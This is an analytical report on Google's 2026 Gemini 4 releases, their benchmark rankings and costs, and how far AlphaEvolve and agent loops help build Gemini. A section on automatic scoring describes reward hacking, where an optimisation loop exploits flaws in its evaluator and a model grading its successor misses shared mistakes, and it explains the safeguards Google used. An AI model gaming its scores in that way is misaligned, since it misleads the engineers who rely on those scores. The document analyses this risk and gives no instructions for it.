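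Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Its free cash flow, the cash from its operations that remains after such spending, was negative for the first time, at about minus $5.9 billion. But revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI services, rose by 82%, and its backlog of orders passed $500 billion. Alphabet promised another significant rise in spending for 2027.

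Sekhon described a chain in which energy becomes compute and compute becomes intelligence. According to an eyewitness account of the talk on the blog of the company LightSource (2026), he said the industry would continue "as long as those scaling curves continue". Self-improvement strengthens the weakest link in this chain. Ordinarily a data centre earns money by serving customers or by training a model that people designed. If models can do research, the same chips also produce ideas for the next model, and spending that looks excessive compared with this year's revenue may be small compared with revenue a few years later. Sekhon admitted that this was a bet, but said that with enough revenue it would "just be a commercial reality".

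Kavukcuoglu's claim that self-improvement is already making Gemini better is therefore a signal to investors that the bet has begun to produce results. It also responds to a doubt about Google. The Next Web reported in its account of Sekhon's talk that competitors had been asking whether DeepMind knew enough about self-improvement to achieve it before OpenAI or Anthropic. The claim could also help with recruitment, after researchers left over the summer for companies that seemed to be ahead. Efrati observed that researchers had been using the term since at least early 2023, but that companies had begun using it publicly only in the weeks before the summit.

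The claim could still be true, since a company that had made a real advance would have the same reasons to announce it. Sekhon's frankness about the air pocket also suggests that the laboratory's executives don't only say what investors want to hear. But justifying the investment would take much more than Kavukcuoglu claimed in November. Faster engineers and a few agents running experiments would make Google's research cheaper, but the savings would be small beside a capital budget of about $200 billion a year. To justify spending on that scale, self-improvement would have to produce models so much better that customers pay far more for them, and do so before the chips Google is buying now become obsolete.

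## Which Gemini models came out under Kavukcuoglu, and did they close the gap?

Google released six general-purpose Gemini models between Kavukcuoglu's promotion in August and his Financial Times interview in late November. The first two were small, cheap models in the existing Gemini 3 family. The other four were from a new generation, Gemini 4, and took Google from tenth place to first on the Intelligence Index, the combined benchmark score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. Google held first place for less than three weeks, and by 18 November its best model was third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had closed most of a wide gap, but its rivals were moving further ahead again by the time the interview appeared.

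### Small models and a missing flagship

Google calls the small, fast versions of Gemini "Flash". Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the documents that describe each model, dates Gemini 3.7 Flash to 13 August. That was eight days after Kavukcuoglu took over, so the change of leadership can have had little effect on it. The model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), describes it as "based on Gemini 3.6 Flash", with better algorithms for reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 2 September.

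The next day Fortune published a critical article by Shao (2026), *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Google's overdue flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still listed as "coming soon" on the company's website. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. Meta had just released a model that overtook all of Google's on the Intelligence Index, and its chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote, "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" Google's best model on the index, 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth.

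The small models were good value, though. Google charged 75 cents per million input tokens for 3.8 Flash and $3.75 per million output tokens, the same as for 3.7 Flash. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) On DeepSWE, which tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did equally well but cost $11.84 per task, compared with $2.36 for 3.8 Flash. Part of the improvement over 3.7 Flash came from writing 30% more on each task and taking more steps, which made the new model about 40% more expensive to use at the same price per token.

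Google had begun to cite the pace of the Flash releases as a sign of recursive self-improvement, which made the missing flagship more awkward. Shao suggests two more ordinary reasons for the pace. Small models need less compute to modify, so several teams can try different ideas at once. Google was also short of chips while developer demand was growing, which gave it a commercial reason to work on the models that were cheapest to run.

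Google's list of model cards still has no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The company moved on to Gemini 4 and announced the first model in that series four weeks after Shao's article. It was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months.

### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. The effort setting controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers, and the scores below are for each model's highest setting.

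| Model | Released | Intended for | Users at launch | Score on version 5 of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | Coding, office work, cyber defence | Selected users; general release on 13 October | 50 |
| Carbon | 28 October | Cybersecurity and tasks that last for days | Selected users | 59, later 60 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Fast everyday work and agents | Everyone | 54 |
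| Neon | 18 November | Complex coding and analysis at lower cost | Paying developers and subscribers | 61 |

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the first of the four as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) adds creative writing to these uses. A second post with the same main title, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), announced the model's release to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The standard price was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount at launch.

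Argon improved most on tasks that take many steps, where Gemini had been weak. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon passed 57% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model above the Flash class, passed about 4%. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI still beat Argon on Terminal-Bench, but it came first on a test of automating business software.

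Carbon arrived two weeks after Argon's general release and about three hours before Alphabet's quarterly earnings call. Google gave it first to a few cybersecurity organisations and to partners in Fairwind, its controlled-access programme for governments and others who defend important systems, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It gave no date for a consumer release. Alphabet's shares still fell by more than 10% after hours that day, because advertising revenue had disappointed investors and free cash flow had dropped to minus $9.1 billion.

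Carbon cost the same as Argon, and the launch discount lasted until 30 November. Google's published results were mostly about security. *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026) lists scores from three tests: 88.2% for finding hidden flaws in real software, 54.8% for proving that a flaw is exploitable and 71.0% for repairing one. Google also reported that its Chrome browser team had found Carbon more than ten times better than other laboratories' large models at writing high-quality patches. That is hard to reconcile with the public tests, on which the leading models are usually within a few points of each other. 虎嗅网 reports that developers complained Carbon was slow, writing at between a quarter and half of the speed they were used to.

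Hydrogen replaced 3.8 Flash. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows", and Google made it available to everyone, including free users of its search engine. *谷歌新Gemini 4，跑分超Argon，搜索引擎上免费用* (机器之心, 2026) reports that it ran demanding data tasks 2 to 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor. Hydrogen, a small model, scored 51 on the index at its default setting and 54 at its highest, overtaking Argon, the flagship from six weeks earlier. This is a better sign of progress than the number of releases, because it shows Google getting more out of a cheaper class of model.

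Google placed Neon between Hydrogen and Carbon, at $3 and $15 per million tokens. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu presented it as a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis. Google released it to paying developers and subscribers without a preliminary stage for security organisations, but restricted access to a separate cybersecurity version. Google reported that Neon ranked first on tests of legal research and tax work, according to AiSeek's news summary *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

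Google released the four models at intervals of 28, 15 and 6 days. Nobody builds a large model in six days, so Google must have developed Hydrogen and Neon alongside each other, and probably alongside Carbon. The shrinking intervals are therefore poor evidence of how long each model took to make. The four models are also different sizes of product rather than successive generations.

### Do the Gemini 4 models share a base model?

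It is unclear from accounts of the releases whether Google trained one large base model and made several versions from it, or trained separate ones. Pichai had said in July that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models", and that Google was already training Gemini 4, according to 9to5Google (2026).

Prices and speeds give some hints about how the models are built. Argon and Carbon have the same standard price and cost almost the same per task, so they could be versions of one base model with different post-training. Neon generates text about twice as fast as Carbon and costs a quarter less per token, so it could be a smaller network. Hydrogen is probably smaller still, because it succeeds the Flash line. But Google sets its prices for commercial reasons, and a model's speed depends partly on the chips that run it.

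虎嗅网 also reports that Google was working on a distilled version of Carbon that it could afford to offer to a billion users. Hydrogen or Neon could be that version. If so, it was trained to imitate Carbon but has a different base model from Carbon's.

If Carbon and Argon share a base, Carbon's nine-point lead came from post-training, where an agent can try many ideas with fairly little compute. If Carbon has a new and larger base, much of the lead may have come from the base's size.

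### What the Intelligence Index measures

The index is a weighted average of nine tests, which Artificial Analysis has changed repeatedly. It revised them on 4 September because the best models were improving so quickly, and gave more weight to questions it keeps private so that companies cannot train their models on the answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, introduced on 27 October, is harder still, and 60% of it relies on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

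Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the four categories, each worth a quarter of the score. Knowledge work includes long office projects with thousands of files, automation of business software and questions about long documents. Coding includes the Terminal-Bench tasks and 132 changes to real open-source projects, which are graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Science gives agents 70 research tasks and 40 hard physics problems. The general category has 3,000 factual questions and 1,000 very difficult exam questions. Nearly everything is in English, and most of it is text.

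Half the score comes from programming and science, so it is a reasonable guide to whether a model could help in a laboratory, but none of the nine tests involves improving another model.

Small leads on the index mean very little. The 70 research tasks carry 15% of the weight, so each additional task a model reliably solves adds 15/70, or about 0.21 points, and solving about five more adds a full point.

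Carbon's lead also depended heavily on avoiding hallucination, which makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' score. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the rate at 11% for Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, its closest rivals. That difference was worth 5 × (0.89 − 0.50), or almost two points. Carbon finished one point ahead of Opus and two ahead of Astra, so with a 50% hallucination rate and the same scores on everything else, it would not have been clearly ahead of either.

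Guessing less is valuable, and it is fair to reward it. But although Carbon placed first, it led only four of the nine tests, mostly in knowledge, science and automation. It trailed in coding and much office work.

### How close did Google get?

At the end of September, Google seemed to have caught up with OpenAI already. Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30. Artificial Analysis welcomed Google back as one of the top three labs.

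Those scores came from version 4.3.2 of the index, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* shows. When the firm switched to version 5 four weeks later, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57, so the change of tests turned a tie into a seven-point deficit. The later result is probably the better guide, since the new tests are harder and companies have less chance to prepare for them. The table includes only version 5 scores because scores from before and after 27 October can't be compared directly.

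| Date | Best Gemini | Best OpenAI model | Best Anthropic model | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Argon, 50 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 8 points behind |
| 28 October | Carbon, 59 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 1 point ahead |
| 18 November | Neon, 61 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 4 points behind |

Google went from eight points behind to one point ahead in a day. It had last been at the top in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Carbon was in limited release, and most of Google's customers had access only to Argon, while the models Carbon beat were already available to customers. Opus 5.5 had been out since at least the end of September, so Google took at least a month to pass it.

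Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not on the index when Carbon took first place. Over the next three weeks, Anthropic's best score rose by seven points, OpenAI's by five and Google's by two. One of Google's two points came when Artificial Analysis raised Carbon's score from 59 to 60.

The other needs a qualification, because Neon scored 61 at a setting called "xhigh", one step above the highest that Carbon offered. At "high", its default and the same setting as Carbon's, it scored 59.6, slightly below Carbon, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Google's best model had therefore hardly changed in ability since October. Google had introduced Neon as a less powerful model than Carbon, so this result doesn't count against Neon, but Google still had no model to match its rivals' new flagships. Its comparison table included Claude Opus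 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, which have similar prices to Neon, and left out the two models that had beaten Neon.

Results on other tests were similar. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) reports that Neon came second on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, and Google reported that it also came second on the Vals Index, another combined ranking. Copes, a developer, compared Neon with Carbon and Opus 5.5 on some small jobs. Neon got every answer right but did a lot of thinking on short tasks, and he concluded that the highest setting was rarely worth paying for.

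Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the latest models had made Google a leader at the frontier again. That was fair in that only two companies were ahead of it, and OpenAI led it by just one point. If he meant that Google had caught up, that had been true a few weeks earlier but no longer was.

### Did Google offer the same ability for less?

A company can also close a gap by offering similar results more cheaply. The price per token is a poor guide, because some models use many more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis therefore works out the average cost of a task on the index, which is roughly

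cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

On version 5 of the index, at standard prices and the highest effort setting, Carbon wrote about 123,000 tokens per task. At $20 per million, those tokens cost about $2.46. The total cost per task was $7.76, so most of it must have come from input, which an agent reads repeatedly during a long task.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
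|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | $7.68 |

Google's models were clearly cheaper than Anthropic's. Carbon scored higher than Opus 5.5 and cost 23% less, and Neon widened the difference. Google compared much less well with OpenAI. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Carbon for about a sixth of the cost. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Neon did at its highest setting and also cost less per task, according to the Korean summary.

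Neon looks better at its default setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found that at that setting it matched Carbon for less than half the cost per task, though Google estimated the saving at only 32%. Both figures are based on Carbon's standard price, which took effect in December. At the half-price rate that applied when Neon came out, a task on Carbon would have cost about $3.88, compared with $6.44 for Neon at "xhigh".

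Neon's lower cost is also weak evidence of better technology. Neon wrote about 15% more tokens per task than Carbon and was cheaper only because Google charged less per token. The same was true of Argon in September. With the launch discount, Argon cost 60% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, even though it wrote 62,000 tokens to Astra's 27,000. Without the discount, it would have cost about 1.2 times as much as Astra. Google has its own chips and a reputation to rebuild, so it may well accept lower margins for a while. Neon's speed is more impressive. It finished an average task in about 21 minutes, compared with 36 for Carbon.

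Google came closest to its rivals in coding, the weakness that had caused it so much trouble in the summer. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which tests a model together with the software that lets it edit and run code. Neon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Neon cost $6.86 per task, Opus $12.61 and Fable $15.47. These scores can't be compared with the October ones, since Carbon and Opus had each lost four points in the meantime, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised the test. But the November scores can be compared with each other, and they show that Google had drawn level with Anthropic at roughly half the cost. This matters more than a point or two on the general ranking for a laboratory that wants its models to help build their successors.

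Sales are harder to interpret. Developers were reportedly spending more on Gemini than on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. If so, Google had won customers there, but the comparison leaves out everyone who buys directly from Google or OpenAI. Spending also rises when a model uses more tokens, so customers could pay Google more than OpenAI for the same amount of work. Demand was also already growing before Gemini 4 came out. Shao reports that, according to Google's second-quarter figures, developers were using its models at a rate of about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

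## What work do AI systems do in building Gemini?

The most detailed public account of an AI system helping to build Gemini dates from 2025. A coding agent called AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, rewrote a small piece of the software that trains Gemini, which cut training time by about 1%. Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely on its chips and data centres. It has also said, in a single sentence, that agent loops refined Gemini 3.8 Flash. AI now produces most of the company's new code. In the cases Google has described in detail, people chose the goal and approved the result.

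### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by a method modelled on natural selection, described in the Google DeepMind white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that gives any version of the program one or more scores.

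The system then picks an earlier version from its database and gives it to Gemini, along with its scores and a few other versions to draw ideas from. Gemini proposes an edit by specifying a passage to find and its replacement. The system makes the edit, runs the new program through the evaluator and stores promising versions with their scores. It then uses the enlarged database to build the next prompt and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

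Selecting by score alone could fill the database with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore tries to keep a variety of programs, since a mediocre one can contain an idea that proves useful later. Correctness is a stricter requirement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a project to speed up calculations on encrypted data, in which only correct programs with high scores went back into the database.

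In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer, better ones. Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part of the system mattered by removing it. On a matrix problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model, and also when it kept returning to the original program instead of building on its own improvements. The small-model result suggests that a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements.

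AlphaEvolve does more than assist, because it chooses which changes to try and runs the experiments itself. But people choose the problem and define the score it optimizes, and engineers decide whether to use what it finds. It therefore belongs with the agents that run their own experiments, and is still far from a closed loop.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. An important kernel in Gemini's training multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Large tables don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and works through those. With small tiles, the chip wastes time moving data, while very large tiles don't fit. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the surrounding operations.

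Google's engineers could search for the best size whenever the shape changed, but this interrupted their research. They could instead write a rule that picks a size for any shape, but this took a lot of time and required a detailed understanding of the chip. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better rule than the experts' rule.

To score the candidates, Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and gave AlphaEvolve half of them. The evaluator timed the kernel on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, using the tile sizes each rule picked. A rule affects only how the kernel divides the work, not the arithmetic, so a bad rule could slow the kernel down but not make its answers wrong. Google used the other half of the shapes to check that the winning rule also worked on matrices that weren't used in the search.

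The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel takes up only a little of the training time. If it accounts for a fraction *f* of that time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19*f*.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *f* ≈ 0.05. The kernel had therefore been taking about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up could not have shortened training by more than about 5%.

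With a 1% saving in training time, a 100-day run finishes a day sooner, or Google can use the spare day to train on about 1% more data. That is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but on its own it makes Gemini cheaper to train rather than more capable.

The engineers saved time too. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind wrote "weeks" instead of months in its announcement two days earlier, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The difference suggests nobody measured this saving as carefully as the kernel's speed.

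This result is different from AlphaEvolve's more famous one, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than mathematicians had needed since 1969. The matrix method changed which multiplications to do, whereas the Gemini kernel does the same arithmetic as before in better-sized pieces.

The kernel is still a case of recursion, since Gemini models proposed the changes and Google used the result to train Gemini. Novikov and colleagues thank Kavukcuoglu for reviewing the work, so by his November 2026 interviews he had known for at least 18 months that Gemini could help to train its successors. The white paper calls the gains "moderate" and says each cycle of the feedback loop took months.

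It also proposed a more ambitious step, which was still a suggestion in 2025. Developers could train a new base model to match what an older one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help, so that the new model starts with abilities the older one reached only after a long search. This would improve the model and lower its cost, and would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too.

### Data centres and chips

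An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if much of its processor is idle, and the idle part goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines that have room for a job. Its winning formula was

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

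where *c* is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the fraction of its free memory.

Suppose a job would use half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine. Then *c* and *m* are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On another machine, the same job would use 90% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, which gives a score of about −10. Borg tends to choose the machine with the higher score, in this case the first, which avoids leaving the second with plenty of free memory but little free processor capacity.

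The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. After the formula also beat the existing one on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, Google introduced it everywhere. Measurements confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Google had considered using a neural network instead, but preferred a formula that engineers could read and debug.

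It is unclear how much of this benefit reaches Gemini. Google's data centres also run its search engine and other services, and the formula deals with processors and memory in general rather than AI chips in particular, so it doesn't follow that Gemini's developers gained 0.7% more compute.

AlphaEvolve contributed less to chip design than Google DeepMind's announcement suggests. It removed unnecessary bits from the description of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues disclose that other software, which engineers use later in the design process, had independently caught the same improvement. Google would therefore have got this saving without AlphaEvolve, although somewhat later. The announcement does not mention the other software.

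AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a kernel for attention, the operation a model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. Google tested this on a model already in use, running on graphics chips. The change reduces the compute needed to answer users' questions but does not shorten training. It could still help research indirectly, because agents that run experiments use much of their compute to generate text.

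### What AlphaEvolve did in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's review *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, then still at Google, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it directly into the chips. The review doesn't make clear whether this was the circuit from 2025 or a new one, and gives no figure for the power or space it saved.

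Other results concerned general computing. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a computer should keep in its cache, a small store of fast memory. Such work had previously taken people months of concerted effort. AlphaEvolve also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and it suggested changes to compilers, the programs that turn code into a form machines can run. Those changes cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. These results make Google's infrastructure cheaper but affect Gemini only indirectly.

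The most relevant sentence in the review mentions progress on neural network components, synthetic data generation and safety measures for advanced models. These could improve a model's abilities or behaviour, not just its cost, but Google DeepMind did not name a model that uses them or say how much they helped.

The review also gave no new figure for Gemini's training, so after another year of much wider use, the 1% saving from 2025 was still the only one with a published figure. Google may have found larger savings and kept them from competitors, but it was willing to publish the earlier figure, so it may also have found nothing comparable.

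The payments company Klarna, a Google customer, did much better with AlphaEvolve, doubling the training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality. Google probably gained less because its specialists had already spent years tuning the code that trains Gemini, which left less for an automatic search to find. Google evidently thinks other companies have room for improvement similar to Klarna's. It introduced AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

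### Agent loops in the Flash launch posts

Between May and September 2026, Google mentioned loops of AI agents in three announcements of new Flash models. Shao compared the announcements and found that only the last included a direct claim about improving Gemini.

In May, Google's *Gemini 3.5* presented a demonstration in which two agents developed a video game in a "rapid self-improvement loop". One agent built the game and the other played it, presumably so the builder could fix any problems. The loop improved the game but did not change Gemini 3.5 Flash. It most resembles a chatbot revising its own draft, though playing the game gives the builder real feedback.

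The August example came closer to AI research. A caption in Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes three agents that used the new model to help train a robotics model, so that the robot learned faster. One AI system helped to make another, but nothing suggests that the robotics model then helped to make a better Gemini, so the process was not recursive. The caption does not explain what the agents decided for themselves, so their work might have been assistance or something more autonomous. Google attributed the improvements in Gemini 3.7 Flash itself to feedback from developers and "algorithmic innovations".

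By July, Gemini had become better at the kind of work a self-improvement loop requires. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, published that month, reports a score of 63.9% on MLE Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning tasks, up from Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49.7% in May.

Google made its strongest claim on 2 September, when *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* described the two models as "further accelerated" by long-running agent loops designed to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shao reports that Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the release "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI".

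Google's wording was more careful than Yao's. "Designed to" describes the loops' purpose, not their results. "Accelerated" could mean that the models became better, or only that Google finished them sooner. The same announcement attributes the gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations" and names only one, which is difficult training in cybersecurity. Although Google was advertising the loops, it did not present them as the main reason Gemini 3.8 Flash was better than its predecessor.

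### What could such a loop change?

Suppose agents test a trial version of Gemini 3.8 Flash and find that it often breaks working code while fixing a bug. They could try to correct this in several ways.

The agents could change the training data by writing examples of careful repairs or removing examples that teach the bad habit. They could create new reinforcement learning tasks with tests that fail if the model damages something else. They could adjust settings, such as the learning rate or the share of training spent on code. They could also fix an error in the training program or make it faster, as AlphaEvolve did. They would then train the model a little more, test it again and keep the change if the results improved. After many rounds, it would be fair to say that the agents had recursively evaluated and refined the model.

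These changes vary greatly in importance. Adjusting settings, as Karpathy's small experiment did, mostly helps a model learn the same things more efficiently, while a well-designed set of practice tasks can teach it to do something it couldn't do before. If the agents in Google's loops invented such tasks, they were doing some of the most valuable work in post-training, but if they only chose between settings that researchers had listed, they were saving the researchers time. The description would still be just about accurate if the loops consisted mainly of tests and people made the changes.

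Google did not say which of these the loops did, how many changes they produced, whether a person approved each one, or how good the model would have been without them. It also did not say which stage of training the loops worked on. Post-training is more likely than pre-training, because pre-training can take months and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out only three weeks after 3.7 Flash. But Google may have started work on 3.8 Flash much earlier.

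Google also did not name the model that ran the agents, so it is unclear whether the process was fully recursive. If Gemini 3.7 Flash ran them, it helped to make a better successor, which could take over its job in the next round. If the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Pro, a larger model that Google's staff were already using in May, then it was improving a smaller model, as in distillation, rather than helping to make its own successor.

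The September claim could therefore mean anything from assistance to agents that run their own experiments. Kavukcuoglu later said that agents control some of the compute for the next Gemini, which makes the more autonomous reading plausible, but no published account connects those agents with the loops behind 3.8 Flash.

### How much of Google's code does AI write?

Improving Gemini's coding was part of a plan for self-improvement. According to a report in The Information that Shao cites, Google had assembled a special team for it by April 2026, with Kavukcuoglu and co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that improves itself, and urged them to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code.

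On 22 April, Pichai said that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). He gave the example of a complex code migration (moving software from one system to another) that agents and engineers together had completed six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, according to Inshorts' *75% of Google's new code is AI-generated*.

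The 75% covers all of Google's new code, including code for products unrelated to training models. Pichai did not give a separate figure for Gemini. Gemini's share could be higher, since AI researchers tend to adopt such tools early, or lower, because mistakes in training code can be very expensive.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value. The scheduling formula that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources is about half a dozen lines long, while a migration can change an enormous amount of code without making any model better. Migrations also suit AI unusually well because the work is repetitive and engineers can check that the software still behaves as it did before, so the sixfold gain would probably not carry over to designing a new training method. The 75% figure shows that AI is assisting on a large scale, but it doesn't show that Gemini models are improving themselves.

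Google's figure is also hard to compare with other companies' figures. EconoTimes cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Google's figure that autumn was 50%, but Sonar asked people for estimates and included code that AI had only assisted with.

In October, Pichai said that the share of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). The change makes sense because a share that has already reached 75% can't rise much further, even if AI's contribution keeps growing, and engineers could raise it by accepting poor code. But productivity and quality are harder to define, so outsiders will find it harder to check any figures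 Google publishes about them.

Google has also trained a version of Gemini, called GfG, for its own programmers. 山下 (2026), in *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容*, describes an October paper on the model, which learned from a trillion tokens of Google's internal data. Some tasks took half the time with its help. This creates a modest loop in which the programmers' past work improves the model and the model speeds up their future work. If the people who build Gemini use GfG, some of that benefit goes into the next Gemini, but they still decide what to build.

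### Why automatic scoring matters

AlphaEvolve depends on its evaluator because it produces far more proposals than people could judge. The strongest results in *AlphaEvolve* all come from problems where a program can measure success, for example by timing a kernel or counting the jobs that fit on a machine. The evaluator determines which of Gemini's proposals survive, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to fitness in natural selection.

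A good evaluator has to use little computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on each proposal. Training a large model takes far more. One of the 8,960-chip groups that trained Gemini 2.5 uses about 1.5 million chip-hours in a week, roughly enough to score 15,000 proposals at 100 hours each. A loop that improves Gemini therefore has to test most of its ideas on small models or short training runs, as Karpathy's agent did.

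The scores also have to be precise, because a search that tries many things will find some that only look good. Suppose that AlphaEvolve tests 1,000 changes that make no difference, and that the errors in their scores follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring change will still appear to beat the original program by about 3.2 standard deviations through luck. This is why Google held back half of the matrix shapes when it tested the new kernel rule. Engineers can time a kernel repeatedly until they are sure of the result, but it is much harder to be sure that a model has become slightly better at reasoning, since its test score can change from one run to the next.

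A loop will exploit any flaw in how its work is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. If an evaluator measured only a kernel's speed, a program that did nothing would score best. Google avoided reward hacking in the kernel and scheduling projects by letting AlphaEvolve change only things that could not make the results wrong. For the attention kernel, the evaluator compared each new version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

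Another AI model can do the scoring when no simple test exists. AlphaEvolve allows this for qualities such as the simplicity of a program, but Novikov and colleagues had not optimised the system for it. A model that grades its successor may also miss the same mistakes as the successor, and the loop would then reinforce them. If Kavukcuoglu is right that no benchmark captures the core of intelligence, no score will show the agents whether Gemini is becoming more intelligent.

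Writing a good evaluator can also take a lot of human work. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement said that researchers had set up most of their mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scoring methods that led the system to valid solutions. They often understood what they wanted only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first attempt. A system like this does much of the work of finding a solution, but people still have to work out what a good solution would be. A closed loop would have to do that without them.

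## How much of Gemini's gain can be credited to self-improvement?

Google has not published a figure, and nobody outside the company has the data to work one out. AI systems probably sped up some of the work on Gemini 4, especially in the later stages of training. But Google had also begun a much larger pre-training run, bought more chips and turned its attention to coding, and any of these could have produced much of the gain.

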